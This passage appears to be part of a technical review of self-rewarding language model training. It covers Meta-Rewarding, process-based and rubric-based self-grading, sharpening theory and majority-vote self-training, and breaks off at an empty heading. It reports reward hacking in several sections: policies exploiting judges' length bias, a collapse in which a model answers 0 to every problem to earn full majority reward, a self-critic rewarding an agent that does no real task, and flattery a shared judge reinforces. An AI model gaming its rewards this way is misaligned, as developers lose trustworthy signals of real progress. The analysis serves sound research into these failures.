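Wu, Yuan and colleagues argue in *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) that the gains from self-rewarding training level off quickly because it trains the model to answer but not to judge. Suppose a judge can tell a poor response from a decent one but not a decent one from an excellent one. Its labels are useful while the policy still writes poor responses. Once most responses are decent, the differences between their scores come mainly from noise or biases such as a preference for length. Further training then teaches the policy little, or teaches it to exploit the biases.

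To train the judge as well, the researchers use the same model in a third role, as a meta-judge. It reads two of its own judgments of the same response and decides which one applies the grading instruction more accurately. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on Yuan and colleagues' judging examples, then ran four iterations, each with 5,000 prompts that Llama 2-Chat 70B had written for the earlier study. For every prompt, the model wrote seven responses and graded each one eleven times, producing about 385,000 judgments per iteration.

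The preference pairs for training the judge come from these judgments:

1. For each prompt, the procedure selects the response whose eleven scores vary most, since this is where the judge is least certain.
2. The meta-judge compares every pair of judgments of that response. It sees each pair in both orders, so 55 pairs require 110 comparisons.
3. The procedure converts the results into a rating for each judgment. The judgments with the highest and lowest ratings form a preference pair.
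4. DPO trains the model on these pairs along with the usual pairs of responses.

The ratings are Elo scores, like those of chess players, and they use the Bradley-Terry formula again. If $\varepsilon_m$ is the rating of judgment $m$, the procedure finds the ratings that maximize

$$\sum_{m,n} B_{mn}\,\log\sigma(\varepsilon_m-\varepsilon_n)$$

where $B_{mn}$ counts the wins of judgment $m$ over judgment $n$. The count corrects for the meta-judge's tendency to favour one position. If 70% of all wins go to the judgment it reads first, a win from first position counts as 0.3 and a win from second position as 0.7.

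Suppose one judgment gives response C a 5 because the citation shows expert knowledge, and another gives it a 3 because the citation looks made up. DPO trains the judge to score responses with such citations lower if the meta-judge prefers the second judgment, and higher if it prefers the first. DeepSeekMath-V2 used a similar arrangement, but mathematicians' grades helped train its meta-verifier. Here the meta-judge has no more knowledge than the judge, so it can help only when comparing two arguments reveals a mistake that the model would otherwise miss.

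### Controlling length

Wu and colleagues also changed how the procedure selects responses. If the highest and lowest average scores for a prompt are $S_{\max}$ and $S_{\min}$, every response that scores at least

$$(1-\rho)\,S_{\max}+\rho\,S_{\min}$$

is in the top tier, and the shortest response in that tier wins. The loser is the longest response in a bottom tier of the same width. The setting $\rho$ is between 0 and 1, and at 0 the procedure returns to picking the highest and lowest scores.

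With the ice scores and $\rho = 0.4$, the top tier starts at $0.6 \times 4.33 + 0.4 \times 2.33 \approx 3.53$ and contains A, A2 and C. C cannot win because it is A plus a citation, and therefore longer than A. If A2 is the shortest, the preference pair becomes A2 over B. In this example, length control would protect the policy from an invented citation even if the judge gave C the highest score, but it would not prevent an exploit that makes responses shorter.

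The researchers used $\rho = 0.4$ in the fourth iteration. With $\rho = 0$, the average response in that iteration was 2,212 characters long instead of 2,003. The meta-judge also favored long judgments, so they removed judge pairs in which the winning judgment exceeded a length limit.

### Better answers without a clearly better judge

For comparison, Wu and colleagues trained a self-rewarding model that had the same length control mechanism but no meta-judge. In this table, each cell gives the plain self-rewarding result first and the Meta-Rewarding result second:

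| Model | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 22.9% | 20.6% | 62.8% |
| After the judging examples | 25.5% | 24.2% | 63.2% |
| Iteration 1 | 26.9% / 27.9% | 23.2% / 25.1% | 63.0% / 57.7% |
| Iteration 2 | 30.4% / 32.7% | 26.3% / 27.4% | 64.1% / 66.6% |
| Iteration 3 | 34.9% / 35.5% | 28.2% / 27.6% | 60.2% / 63.4% |
| Iteration 4 | 35.5% / 39.4% | 27.3% / 29.1% | 61.5% / 63.0% |

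Meta-Rewarding raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 22.9% to 39.4% and the Arena-Hard score from 20.6% to 29.1%. Since the AlpacaEval figures adjust for length, they are stronger evidence of better answers than the original Llama 2 results. In the first iteration, selecting responses with the model's own judgments led to a win rate of 27.9%, compared with 24.6% when the researchers used Starling-RM-34B, a larger external reward model with 34 billion parameters. They think Starling's preference for long answers may have caused the lower win rate.

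The meta-judge accounts for only part of the improvement. Self-rewarding without it produced about three-quarters of the AlpacaEval gain. On Arena-Hard, the two methods ended 1.8 points apart, and each score has a margin of error of about two points.

The timing also complicates the comparison. On AlpacaEval, the methods were only 0.6 points apart after the third iteration, and most of the final gap appeared in the fourth. Wu and colleagues trained the judge only in the first two iterations. The improved judge might still have helped later, but the two methods also used different length settings in the fourth iteration. With a setting closer to Meta-Rewarding's, the plain version reached 35.8%.

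There was good reason to stop training the judge. When two judgments gave different scores, the meta-judge initially preferred the higher score 63% of the time, but after one iteration of training it did so 98% of the time. It also increasingly favoured whichever judgment it read first. Two iterations of judge training raised the average score from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5, which left little room to separate good responses from better ones.

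Agreement with people rose to 66.6% in the second iteration, then fell to 63.0%, almost where it started. Wu and colleagues suggest that the later judges had adapted to the model's own responses and become less accurate on the human-written ones in the test. Their test on model-written responses gives this explanation only mixed support. On 170 pairs for which GPT-4 had a consistent preference, the judge's agreement with GPT-4 rose from 56.0% to 57.4%, a difference of two or three pairs. On pairs that the judge selected as its own best and worst, agreement rose from 55.8% to 64.5%, but it reached 64.4% without a meta-judge.

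The improvement in the judge's agreement with people disappeared, even though the answers kept getting better. *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (2026), a later survey, understates this when it describes the results as improvements that slow down in later iterations. Better answers are not evidence of a better judge, because an imperfect judge can still produce useful labels if it ranks the best and worst of seven responses correctly more often than not.

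### When two internal rewards disagree

A self-rewarding model trained with DPO offers two ways to compare responses. The model can judge them, or researchers can calculate each response's DPO score $s_\theta$ from the first section, which measures how much more likely the response is under the policy than under a reference model. *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) found that the two methods disagreed on about half of all pairs when Mistral-7B was trained by the original procedure.

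The judge and the DPO score disagreed about half the time, as often as they would by chance. The judge was probably the weaker of the two. On RewardBench, it picked the right response only about half the time, even excluding pairs it scored as ties. When the researchers labeled the pairs with the DPO score instead, the policy improved more.

Their method trains the two rewards, the judge's and the DPO score, to agree, and applies DPO only to pairs on which they already do. The agreement training adjusts one reward at a time toward the other, provided the other's confidence is above 70%. Suppose the judge gives A an 80% chance of beating C, while the DPO score implies 40%. DPO skips the pair because the two rewards predict different winners. The judge's 80% is above the threshold, so it becomes a target for the DPO score. The DPO score implies only a 60% chance that C wins, which is below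 the threshold, so the judge is not trained to match it.

This worked well in two sets of experiments, each with three iterations:

| Starting model and method | Length-controlled win rate, before | After | Average response length, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, original self-reward | 10.7% | 10.7% | 965 | 1,192 |
| Mistral-7B, consistent rewards | 10.8% | 24.9% | 953 | 1,941 |
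| Mistral-7B-Instruct, original self-reward | 23.5% | 24.0% | 1,549 | 2,871 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, consistent rewards | 22.1% | 35.0% | 1,576 | 2,161 |

These are AlpacaEval 2 results. On Mistral-7B, the method also beat training with an external reward model, which reached 15.9%.

The third row of the table casts doubt on the original Llama 2 results. Plain self-reward raised the win rate of Mistral-7B-Instruct from 16.1% to 28.4%, a gain similar to that of Llama 2 70B, but nearly all of it disappeared after adjusting for length. Llama 2 70B's gain may still have been real, since it was a much larger model and may have been a better judge, but its responses lengthened even more than Mistral's.

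It is less clear which part of the method caused the improvement. The researchers also averaged the judge's predictions over four versions of the grading prompt and penalized long responses. Removing any one component from the last iteration lowered the win rate by 1 to 2.5 points, but each of these tests started from a policy that had already trained for two iterations with the full method.

On RewardBench, the judge's reward and the DPO score were more accurate on the pairs where they agreed than either was alone. But like the members of an ensemble, they can share errors, especially since the judge's earlier labels helped train the DPO score. Training them to agree could then reinforce those errors.

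### Judging one step at a time

Self-reward had done little for mathematics, which may be partly because the judge gave a long solution a single score. In *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4o, used as a judge, agreed with people 32% of the time when it scored whole solutions and 88% of the time when it compared two candidates for the next step.

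Their policy therefore writes six candidates for each step of a solution. It then acts as the judge and compares each candidate with the other five, giving a candidate one point for each win. The best and worst candidates form a preference pair, and the solution continues from the best one. If all six have the same score, the procedure discards the previous step and tries again from there. DPO then trains the model on these pairs. For example, if the problem is to solve $3x + 6 = 18$, a candidate that writes $3x = 24$ can lose before the policy builds more lines on the mistake.

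After three rounds of self-reward, average accuracy on six math benchmarks rose from 51.3% to 55.7% for a 7-billion-parameter model and from 55.9% to 60.6% for a 72-billion-parameter model. With whole-solution scoring, the smaller model's accuracy rose from 51.9% to 53.1%, and the larger model's fell from 57.1% to 55.8%.

The averages make the improvement look more certain than it is. Two of the six benchmarks, AIME 2024 and AMC 2023, are small competition sets. The larger model's gains on them correspond to three and five more correct answers, and these eight answers account for about four-fifths of its average gain. Its gains on the other four benchmarks ranged from 0.8 to 2.3 points. The smaller model's improvement is more convincing, because it gained about three points or more on three of the larger benchmarks.

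The judges did not improve during self-reward. On 500 held-out comparisons of steps, the smaller model's accuracy went from 92.8% to 92.2%, and the larger model's stayed at 95.6%. They had already learned to judge from the seed data, which raised the smaller model's accuracy from 57.2% and the larger model's from 73.4%. Zhang and colleagues used two other models to create that data. A reward model trained on PRM800K, a dataset of labels for individual reasoning steps, found good and bad steps, and OpenAI's o1 wrote the judgments. The self-reward rounds then used the judging ability learned from this data to improve the policy.

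### Grading against expert rubrics

Developers can supply expert criteria with every prompt instead of teaching the model at the start what a good answer is. *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning* (Ye, Yue and colleagues, 2025) does this with HealthBench, whose physician-written rubrics average about eleven criteria per prompt. The policy, Qwen3-32B, writes four responses and then checks each one against every criterion. A response's reward is the sum of the points for the criteria the policy marks as met, divided by the total positive points available.

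Suppose a rubric awards 5 points for advising emergency care and 3 for asking about medication, and deducts 4 for recommending a specific dose. A response that advises emergency care but also recommends a dose scores $(5-4)/8 = 0.125$. The physicians set the criteria, and the model only decides whether the response meets each one. GRPO trains the policy on these rewards, and the updated policy grades the next batch, so the judge changes at every step instead of once per round.

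This study also includes the comparison that Yuan and colleagues did not report. In one run, the original Qwen3-32B remained the grader throughout. In the others, the policy graded itself. All of them trained on 4,000 easier HealthBench prompts, and GPT-4.1 graded the results on 1,000 hard ones:

| Model | HealthBench Hard score |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B before training | 0.147 |
| Trained with a fixed grader | 0.446 |
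| Trained with self-grading | 0.486 |
| Trained with self-grading, more random sampling of grades | 0.500 |

Most of the gain came from training on the rubrics, which worked well even with a fixed grader. Self-grading added 0.040, or 0.054 with the more random grades. Because it needed no separate grader, each training step also took 25% to 35% less time on half as many processors.

It is unclear whether the extra gain came from better grading. Ye and colleagues scored each model's grading skill by comparing its decisions with physicians'. GPT-4.1 scored 0.709, the original Qwen3-32B 0.670, and the policy trained with the fixed grader 0.675. They describe grading skill in the self-grading run as rising and falling with response length, which they see as the start of a virtuous cycle. But self-grading also led the policy to write long responses sooner, and longer responses could have earned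 more points without any improvement in grading.

Qwen3-32B also graded its own responses leniently, giving them an average of 0.288 before training, almost twice GPT-4.1's 0.147. GPT-4.1's final scores show that the policy did not simply exploit this leniency. But because GPT-4.1 used the same kind of rubrics, its scores can't reveal problems that the rubrics miss. The trained model's answers became more complete but less concise and readable, much like those in Mahmoud and colleagues' rubric experiments.

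The model's score of 0.500 was higher than GPT-5's 0.462, but this does not mean it is a better medical assistant in general. It had trained on 4,000 prompts from the same benchmark, and the study did not test it in any other field. When the researchers replaced the expert prompts and rubrics with synthetic ones, the policy still improved, but less than it had with the expert data and a fixed grader. The experts' criteria seem to have mattered more than the choice of grader.

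### Training the judge directly

Judges have improved more clearly in some studies that train them to judge. *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations* (2025) trained a judge for models that handle both images and text. The judge's accuracy rose by an average of 10% on two benchmarks in the first of four iterations, and by about 3% in each later one. As the judge improved, the procedure kept a larger share of the generated examples for training, rising from 19% to 43%. This shows that a judge can improve without new human labels, but no policy was learning to exploit its scores at the same time.

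*J-Zero* (2026) is closer to online reward model training, because its judge adapts while a policy trains. On RM-Bench, a test set for reward models, the judge's accuracy rose from 92.6% to 94.0%. It improved most on chat, by 3.7 points, and on difficult comparisons. Difficult comparisons matter most late in training, when a strong policy rarely writes an obviously bad response. The overall gain is modest, partly because the judge was already accurate. RM-Bench, like VerifyBench, also uses a fixed set of responses, which may not include the current policy's exploits.

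## When does self-reward fail?

A policy can learn from its own judgments only if it recognizes good responses more reliably than it writes them. Researchers call this difference the generation-verification gap. For example, checking a finished sudoku takes much less time than solving it. A language model may similarly detect arithmetic errors that it often makes itself.

Suppose the policy answers a question correctly with probability $p$. It writes two responses, and when exactly one is correct, it picks that one with probability $a$. Compared with a random choice, its pick is more likely to be correct by

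$$2p(1-p)\left(a-\tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

With $p = 0.6$ and $a = 0.8$, picking raises accuracy from 60% to about 74%, and training on the picks can make the policy more accurate. If $a = 0.5$, the judge is guessing, and its labels carry no information about correctness. If $a = 0.3$, which could happen when wrong answers are worded more confidently, picking lowers accuracy to about 50%, and training on the picks makes the policy worse. The gap also vanishes as $p$ approaches zero, because the judge can't choose a correct response that the policy never writes.

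A model can catch some of its own errors but not others. It may be able to find a mistake in a calculation by redoing it, but if it doesn't know whether a cited paper exists, rereading its answer won't help.

### Sharpening

Training a model on its own output can't give it information it lacks, so any improvement needs another explanation. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block et al., 2024) suggests that models have knowledge that ordinary sampling doesn't bring out.

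Suppose a model starts its answer with "The" 60% of the time and "Ice" 40% of the time. After "The", it splits evenly between two continuations, so each of those responses has a probability of 0.3. After "Ice", it always continues the same way, so that response has a probability of 0.4. Picking the most likely word at each step gives a response that starts with "The", even though the most likely full response starts with "Ice". A real model has far too many possible responses to search them all, but computing the probability of any one of them is easy.

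Huang and colleagues use the term sharpening for any process that shifts a model toward responses with a higher self-reward, meaning a score that comes from the model alone. Their theory uses the simplest such score, the log-probability that the original model $\pi_{\text{base}}$ gives to the response. With this reward, the policy that maximizes the KL-penalized objective from the first section is

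$$\pi(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\log \pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)/\beta} \;=\; \pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)^{\,1+1/\beta}$$

where $\propto$ means that the probabilities still have to be rescaled to sum to one. With $\beta = 1$, the update squares each probability. Suppose that a question has three possible answers with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Their squares are 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04, which rescale to about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11.

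The same update raises accuracy from 50% to 66% if the first answer is correct, but lowers it from 30% to 24% if the second is correct. Self-reward rises by the same amount in both cases.

Whether sharpening helps therefore depends on how often the most likely response is good. Huang and colleagues sampled 50 responses to each prompt and kept the one with the highest log-probability. Across seven models and six tasks, this often beat picking the most likely word at each step. On the MATH dataset, one small model, Phi-3.5-Mini, assigned noticeably higher probability to its correct responses than to its incorrect ones. This is encouraging for reasoning problems, but it isn't evidence about questions where the most common answer is a popular misconception.

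### What "Why Self-Rewarding Works" guarantees

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* extends this theory to repeated rounds. In each round, the current policy writes $n$ pairs of responses, and its own log-probabilities serve as the rewards. A DPO-style update then produces the next policy, with the current one as the reference. If every update were exact and $\beta$ stayed at 1, the three answers would change as follows:

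| Answer | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| Second | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| Third | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.02 | under 0.01 |

Real updates are inexact because they use a limited number of samples. The difficulty depends on how confident the policy is at the start, which the paper measures with a condition number $\kappa_0$. This is the average of $1/p$ over prompts, where $p$ is the probability of the policy's most likely response. For the question above, $\kappa_0 = 2$. Long responses give much larger values. If the policy never gives any word more than a 90% chance, its most likely 100-word response has a probability below 0.00003, and $\kappa_0$ exceeds 37,000.

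A single round can fail badly from such a start. The paper counts a failure when the new policy gives its own most likely response a probability of at most one half. In the hardest cases, no algorithm can get the failure rate much below $\sqrt{\kappa_0\log|\Pi|/n}$, where $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies that training could produce. One round is therefore unreliable when $\kappa_0$ is about as large as $n$.

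After $T$ rounds, the guarantee is

$$P_x\big[\pi_T(y_T^*\mid x)\le 1-\delta\big] \;\lesssim\; \frac{B_T}{\gamma\,\delta\sqrt{n}}, \qquad B_T = c^{-1/2} + \kappa_0^{1/2}\,(1+\sqrt{nc})^{-(T-1)/2}$$

The left side is the share of prompts for which the final policy gives its most likely response, $y_T^*$, a probability of $1-\delta$ or less. The symbol $\lesssim$ omits constants and logarithmic factors. The constant $c$ is the lowest probability that the policy gives its most likely response on any prompt in any round, and $\gamma$ is the smallest gap in log-probability between that response and the second most likely one. The proof assumes that $c$ and $\gamma$ are positive, that $\beta$ is small (at most on the order of $1/\sqrt{n}$), and that the model can represent the ideal updated policy.

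The last term of $B_T$, which contains the effect of the starting model, shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. With $n = 10{,}000$ and $c = 0.25$, each extra round divides it by about seven. The paper presents this as the reason self-reward can overcome a poor start.

That conclusion is too strong. The definition of $c$ includes the starting model, so $\kappa_0$ is at most $1/c$, and the term that fades never exceeds the term that remains. Extra rounds can therefore at most halve the bound. In the example, $B_T$ can fall from at most 4 to 2. A starting model with very low confidence makes $c$ small, which permanently raises the bound.

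A bigger limitation is that the guarantee covers only the policy's confidence, so a policy that becomes 98% sure of a wrong answer satisfies it as well as one that becomes 98% sure of the right answer.

The result also doesn't carry over directly to the methods in the previous section, where a model reads a response and writes a grade. Exact sharpening never changes the order of the responses, so the second answer in the table can't overtake the first. But a written grade can favour a response that the policy rarely produces, and training can then make that response the most common. Every added word lowers a response's log-probability or leaves it unchanged, so a log-probability reward also tends to favour short responses, whereas models that write grades often favour long ones.

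### Rewarding agreement

In mathematics, researchers can compare self-reward directly with correct answers. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on majority agreement. At each step, the policy wrote 32 solutions to each of 16 problems. The most common final answer to a problem became its label, and each solution earned 1 for matching the label and 0 otherwise. Because the labels came from the current policy, the judge changed at every step. In comparison runs, the labels came from an answer key.

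Self-training at first roughly doubled accuracy on held-out competition problems with each of three training sets. With two of the sets, peak accuracy matched the accuracy reached by training with the answer key. With the third, DAPO, which has 17,398 harder problems, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps at about 75% of the level that training with the answer key eventually reached, and then collapsed.

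The self-reward and the KL divergence from the original model both jumped just as accuracy collapsed. The policy had started writing nearly random text followed by almost the same final answer to every problem. This strategy maximizes the reward, because if all 32 solutions agree, each earns 1 whatever the problem was. Training on the MATH dataset for more than two passes led to the same collapse.

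The policy may still be able to solve the problems after such a collapse. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives two examples from a Qwen2.5-3B policy trained on science questions. In one, it correctly calculated that a solution needs 68.4 grams of sucrose, and in the other, it derived the correct formula for a wheel's maximum speed. It gave 0 as the final answer to both problems and received full reward.

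*Co-rewarding* (2025) also reports this failure, with sharp declines under majority voting for three other Qwen models. A variant that also used rephrased questions kept its voting accuracy stable. Rephrasing can expose answers that depend on a question's wording, but it would not catch a policy that answers 0 to everything.

### Why wrong labels can still help

*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that, on a single prompt, a majority reward drives the probability of the most likely response toward 1, even if that response is wrong. If training on one prompt did not affect the others, self-training could never correct a wrong majority. But all prompts share the same model parameters, so training on one problem can change the answer to another.

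Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, found that the majority answer was wrong on 76 of the prompts they analysed from the first training batch for Qwen3-4B-Base. They estimated that the update from the whole batch would still raise expected accuracy on 82% of those prompts. In related measurements, less than 1% of the change in a prompt's output came from its own label, and the rest came from the other prompts in the batch. During training, held-out problems with a wrong majority answer switched to a correct one about three times as often as random resampling would explain.

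Whether the wrong labels do lasting harm depends on how their errors combine. If 100 errors push the parameters in unrelated directions, their total is only about 10 times as large as one error. If they all push the same way, the total is 100 times as large. For very large batches, Wilson and colleagues show that the sideways part of the update, relative to the size of the correct update, approaches

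$$\varepsilon\,\frac{s_e}{s_g}\sqrt{\frac{\rho_e}{\rho_g}}$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the share of prompts with wrong labels. The typical sizes of the errors and the correct updates are $s_e$ and $s_g$, and $\rho_e$ and $\rho_g$ measure how closely each kind aligns across prompts. Suppose that 30% of the labels are wrong and $s_e = s_g$. If the errors are unrelated, $\rho_e = 0$ and the sideways push disappears. If the errors are as closely aligned as the correct updates, the push is 30% as large as the correct update, and a bigger batch won't reduce it.

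The measurements fit this account. Across five models, training on majority-vote labels moved the parameters in the same average direction as training on the answer key, within measurement error. Randomly flipping up to 30% of the correct labels did not change that direction. Flipping the same share by a rule that marked long correct answers as wrong and short incorrect answers as right did change it.

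This helps explain how self-training can work well and then collapse. Early on, when the majority answer is wrong, the mistake is mostly specific to that problem. But "always answer 0" is a single behaviour that earns reward on every problem, so its effects add up. Wilson and colleagues didn't derive the collapse from their formula, and they measured agreement between single updates. Over a whole run, training with the answer key still finished ahead of self-training.

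Self-reward can fail on open-ended tasks when the judge makes systematic errors, because averaging across prompts can't remove them. For example, a judge that rewards invented citations will reward them on every prompt.

### Keeping self-training from collapsing

Shafayat and colleagues tested three ways to avoid the collapse. The first was to stop training early, using 1% of the DAPO problems (about 174) as a labelled validation set. Accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on every test set, so this small sample was enough to choose a good stopping point.

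They also generated all the majority labels once with the original model and kept them fixed. Training became much more stable and reached about the same accuracy, so letting the judge change along with the policy added instability and no clear benefit in this experiment. Ye and colleagues' rubric experiment in the previous section slightly favored a changing judge, but there the policy graded against physicians' criteria.

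The third method was to train only on the easiest third of the problems. This delayed the collapse, and accuracy kept improving over three passes through the data until it was comparable to that of a model trained on the full set with the answer key. Choosing the problems by how strongly the original model's answers agreed with each other also worked, so this method needs no answer key. But the model must already be able to solve the problems fairly often, which limits the method's use for teaching it something much harder.

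A small training set can also prevent the collapse. When Shafayat and colleagues trained directly on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, without using the correct answers, the policy settled on one answer for each problem. All its solutions to a problem then earned the same reward, which gave it no signal to learn from, and training stalled before the policy began giving the same answer to every problem.

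### A critic that was useful only offline

*RLVP* (Li and Shi, 2026) tested written self-judgment on multi-step tasks. In one test, Qwen3-4B acted as an airline customer-service agent in the τ-bench benchmark. The same model, acting as a critic, also read records of these conversations and predicted which ones had failed.

As a diagnostic tool, the critic was fairly good. On failures in which the agent had broken no explicit rule, its F1 score was 0.63. This score combines the share of failures it caught with the share of its warnings that were right, and 1 is perfect. A set of hand-written rules scored 0.23. But the results reversed when Li and Shi used each signal to train the agent for 20 iterations:

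| Training signal | Task reward, early | Task reward, late |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome of the task | 0.09 | 0.50 |
| Hand-written rules | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| Self-critic | 0.01 | 0.00 |

A critic can be right often enough to help a developer sort through failures and still let a policy easily score well without doing the task. Li and Shi describe this as moving the reward hacking into the critic. But the self-critic run was already near zero at the early measurement, so the table doesn't show the gradual rise and fall seen in other cases of reward hacking. The agent may have stopped taking useful actions almost immediately.

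A second experiment tested whether the critic failed because it kept changing. Li and Shi trained a 1.7-billion-parameter agent on customer-service tasks that it always failed at first, and penalized each rule violation. To detect violations, they used either a program, a critic that changed with the policy, or a frozen critic. Both critics caught every violation, and about 6% of their warnings were false. Agents trained with either critic never completed a task and averaged about 0.94 violations per episode, compared with 0.38 for agents trained with the program.

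Since the frozen critic did no better, Li and Shi blame the false warnings, but the evidence is thin. Over three runs, the program's success rate averaged 0.33 with a standard deviation of 0.47, which is what one complete success and two complete failures would give. Adding false warnings to the program's output would have tested this explanation more directly. The results also need independent replication, partly because a coding agent ran the experiments and wrote the paper under the researchers' direction.

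### Length bias and self-preference

Model judges also have biases that are not specific to any task. *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* lists preferences for long responses and for the judge's own writing among the recurring biases.

Length bias is a direct problem for self-reward because the policy can always write more. In Zhou, Guo and colleagues' experiment with Mistral-7B-Instruct, longer responses accounted for nearly all of the apparent gain. Each round of training with this bias makes long answers more common, so the next round compares longer answers with each other and can increase length again.

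Self-preference, by contrast, cancels out when the judge compares responses from a single policy, as it usually does in self-reward. If a judge adds half a point to everything it writes, responses A and B from the ice example both gain half a point and A keeps its lead. The bias matters more when the judge compares the policy's responses with those of a person or another model, and it can make the policy's average score misleading.

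Ye and colleagues found that Qwen3-32B grades its own medical responses generously. This doesn't cleanly measure self-preference, because the model may be equally lenient with other models' responses. To distinguish self-preference from general leniency, researchers would need to compare how both judges score other models' responses of similar quality.

Self-preference no longer cancels out between a model's own responses if the judge favors the ones that sound more familiar. It would then give higher grades to text to which the model already assigns high probability, so written grading would act partly like sharpening. A familiar mistake could get a higher grade than a surprising but correct answer.

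### Errors that pass both the policy and the judge

The main oversight concern is that the policy and the judge share the same weights. If the model has learned a false medical claim, it may repeat the claim in its answers and then mark those answers as accurate. If it has learned to treat flattery as good service, it may flatter the user and then give those answers high scores. With a separate judge, the same error would have to arise in both models for this to happen.

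The effect of self-reward on a false claim depends on how many of the model's responses to a prompt contain it. If all of them do, the claim can't affect which response wins, and self-reward leaves it in place. If only some do, the result depends on whether the judge treats the claim as true. If it does, it will score the responses that include the claim higher, and training will make them more common.

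Self-scores rise whether the policy is improving or only getting better at satisfying a mistaken judge, so they can't be used to tell the two apart. In Zhou's GSM8K experiment, they rose without any gain in accuracy. The collapse in Shafayat and colleagues' experiment was visible as a sudden jump in both reward and KL divergence, but a gradual drift toward flattery might cause no such jump.

A model that writes and judges with the same weights can still catch its own errors, because the two tasks are different. A grading instruction can direct its attention to a fault it overlooked while writing. But this doesn't always work. Li and Shi found that their critic almost never noticed when an agent overwrote a file without reading it first, even when its instructions included the rule against doing so. Larger critics had the same problem.

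Wang and colleagues argue more broadly that a policy and an evaluator that adapt to each other often end up with the same blind spots instead of removing them. This can also happen with two separate models, so sharing weights probably worsens the problem rather than creating it. Sharing weights makes shared errors more likely and removes one opportunity to notice them.

### Adding outside information

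One response is to keep training the judge on human preferences. *URPO* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) argues that a model without this outside data may learn to exploit its own scoring. The method trains a single Qwen2.5-7B model on batches that mix three kinds of data: problems with known answers, open-ended prompts for which the model scores its own responses, and sets of responses with a known preference order, which the model is rewarded for scoring in that order.

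The reward for judging is Kendall's $\tau$, the number of pairs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs. Suppose people rank the ice responses A, A2, C, B, but the model places C first because of C's invented citation. The model gets four of the six pairs right and two wrong, so its reward is $(4-2)/6 \approx 0.33$ instead of 1. GRPO then makes judgments like this one less likely. The same weights grade the policy's new responses, so the correction can carry over to those grades.

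URPO did slightly better than training with a separate reward model. It scored 44.84 versus 42.24 on AlpacaEval, averaged 35.66 versus 32.66 on reasoning tests, and scored 85.15 versus 83.55 as a judge on RewardBench. These comparisons show that one model can both generate and judge responses when it has outside data, but they don't measure how quickly it would go wrong without that data. The known rankings can also come from another AI model's preferences, which would bring in that model's errors. Preference data collected in advance can correct a new exploit only if some of the examples happen to contain it.

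Verifiable tasks are a second source of correction. An answer key doesn't depend on the model's judgment, so a wrong solution can't earn reward by sounding right. But a policy can get every math problem right and still flatter its users. Li and Shi found a similar limit with the airline agent. Their rules could identify booking changes the airline doesn't allow, but not which of the allowed changes the customer wanted.

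Developers can also use a separate judge, ideally one built from a different base model and different data. The policy and judge then no longer share weights, but a policy can also exploit a separate fixed judge, and an independent judge isn't necessarily more accurate. In the first round of Meta-Rewarding, the model's own judgments produced a better policy than a larger outside reward model did. A separate judge may be more useful as an occasional check. If its scores stop rising while the self-scores keep rising, the developer has a reason to look at the responses.

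The most direct check is human evaluation that is not used in training. With 400 blind comparisons between the current policy and an earlier one, the standard error of the win rate is about 2.5 percentage points, small enough to detect a substantial decline. The evaluators need fresh responses from the current policy and time to look up facts. Without that time, they may approve of invented citations, much as Bai and colleagues' crowdworkers accepted broken web addresses.

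## Why do developers usually keep the reward model fixed during a training run?

Developers usually update the reward model between training runs and keep it fixed during them. In *Scalable Reinforcement Post-Training Beyond Static Human Prompts*, Ye, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) call a fixed reward model "de facto practice in industry". They were all affiliated with Google DeepMind, so they knew at least one large developer well, but they cite only one source for the claim. Their method, eva, generates new prompts during training, and they leave continual reward model training to future work.

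It is hard to check how common it is to keep the reward model fixed, because most laboratories disclose little about how they train a model after pretraining. Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) complain in *Rufus-Air* that these recipes are "reported thinly" and most often omit the details another team would need. A laboratory may mention RLHF without saying which model scored the responses or when that model last changed.

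Chang and colleagues at Amazon published their full recipe. They trained GLM-4.5-Air-Base, an open-weight model with 106 billion parameters, in eight stages. They ran RLHF last because a learned reward is easy to exploit, and a late stage gives the policy less time to exploit it. The rewards came from Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a public reward model, and the recipe includes no step for updating it. The policy's win rate on Arena-Hard v2, with Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, rose from 83.1% to 89.1% on hard prompts and from 38.6% to 53.0% on creative writing. Three other benchmark scores they tracked during the stage changed by at most 1.3 points. They released the model from iteration 29, so a fixed reward model was good enough for a short final stage.

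The team dealt with the reward model's weaknesses by changing the prompts. They first tried the varied instructions in HelpSteer3, a public preference dataset, but the reward model could not score the responses reliably, and the policy got worse at scientific reasoning and following instructions. They then switched to 75,815 prompts from HH-RLHF, an older dataset with much shorter responses. With online reward model training, they would instead have collected labels on the difficult prompts. Choosing easier prompts costs less than collecting labels, but the policy then gets no RLHF on the tasks the reward model can't score reliably.

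Two other methods prepare the judge in advance. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), several frontier models grade sample responses against a rubric, and a smaller model learns to reproduce their median grade on each criterion before it scores the policy. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) uses self-reward, but the judge is a frozen copy of the policy from the start of training.

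Developers rarely explain why they keep the reward model fixed. Published experiments support some of the likely reasons, and outsiders have to infer the others from how training works.

### A moving target

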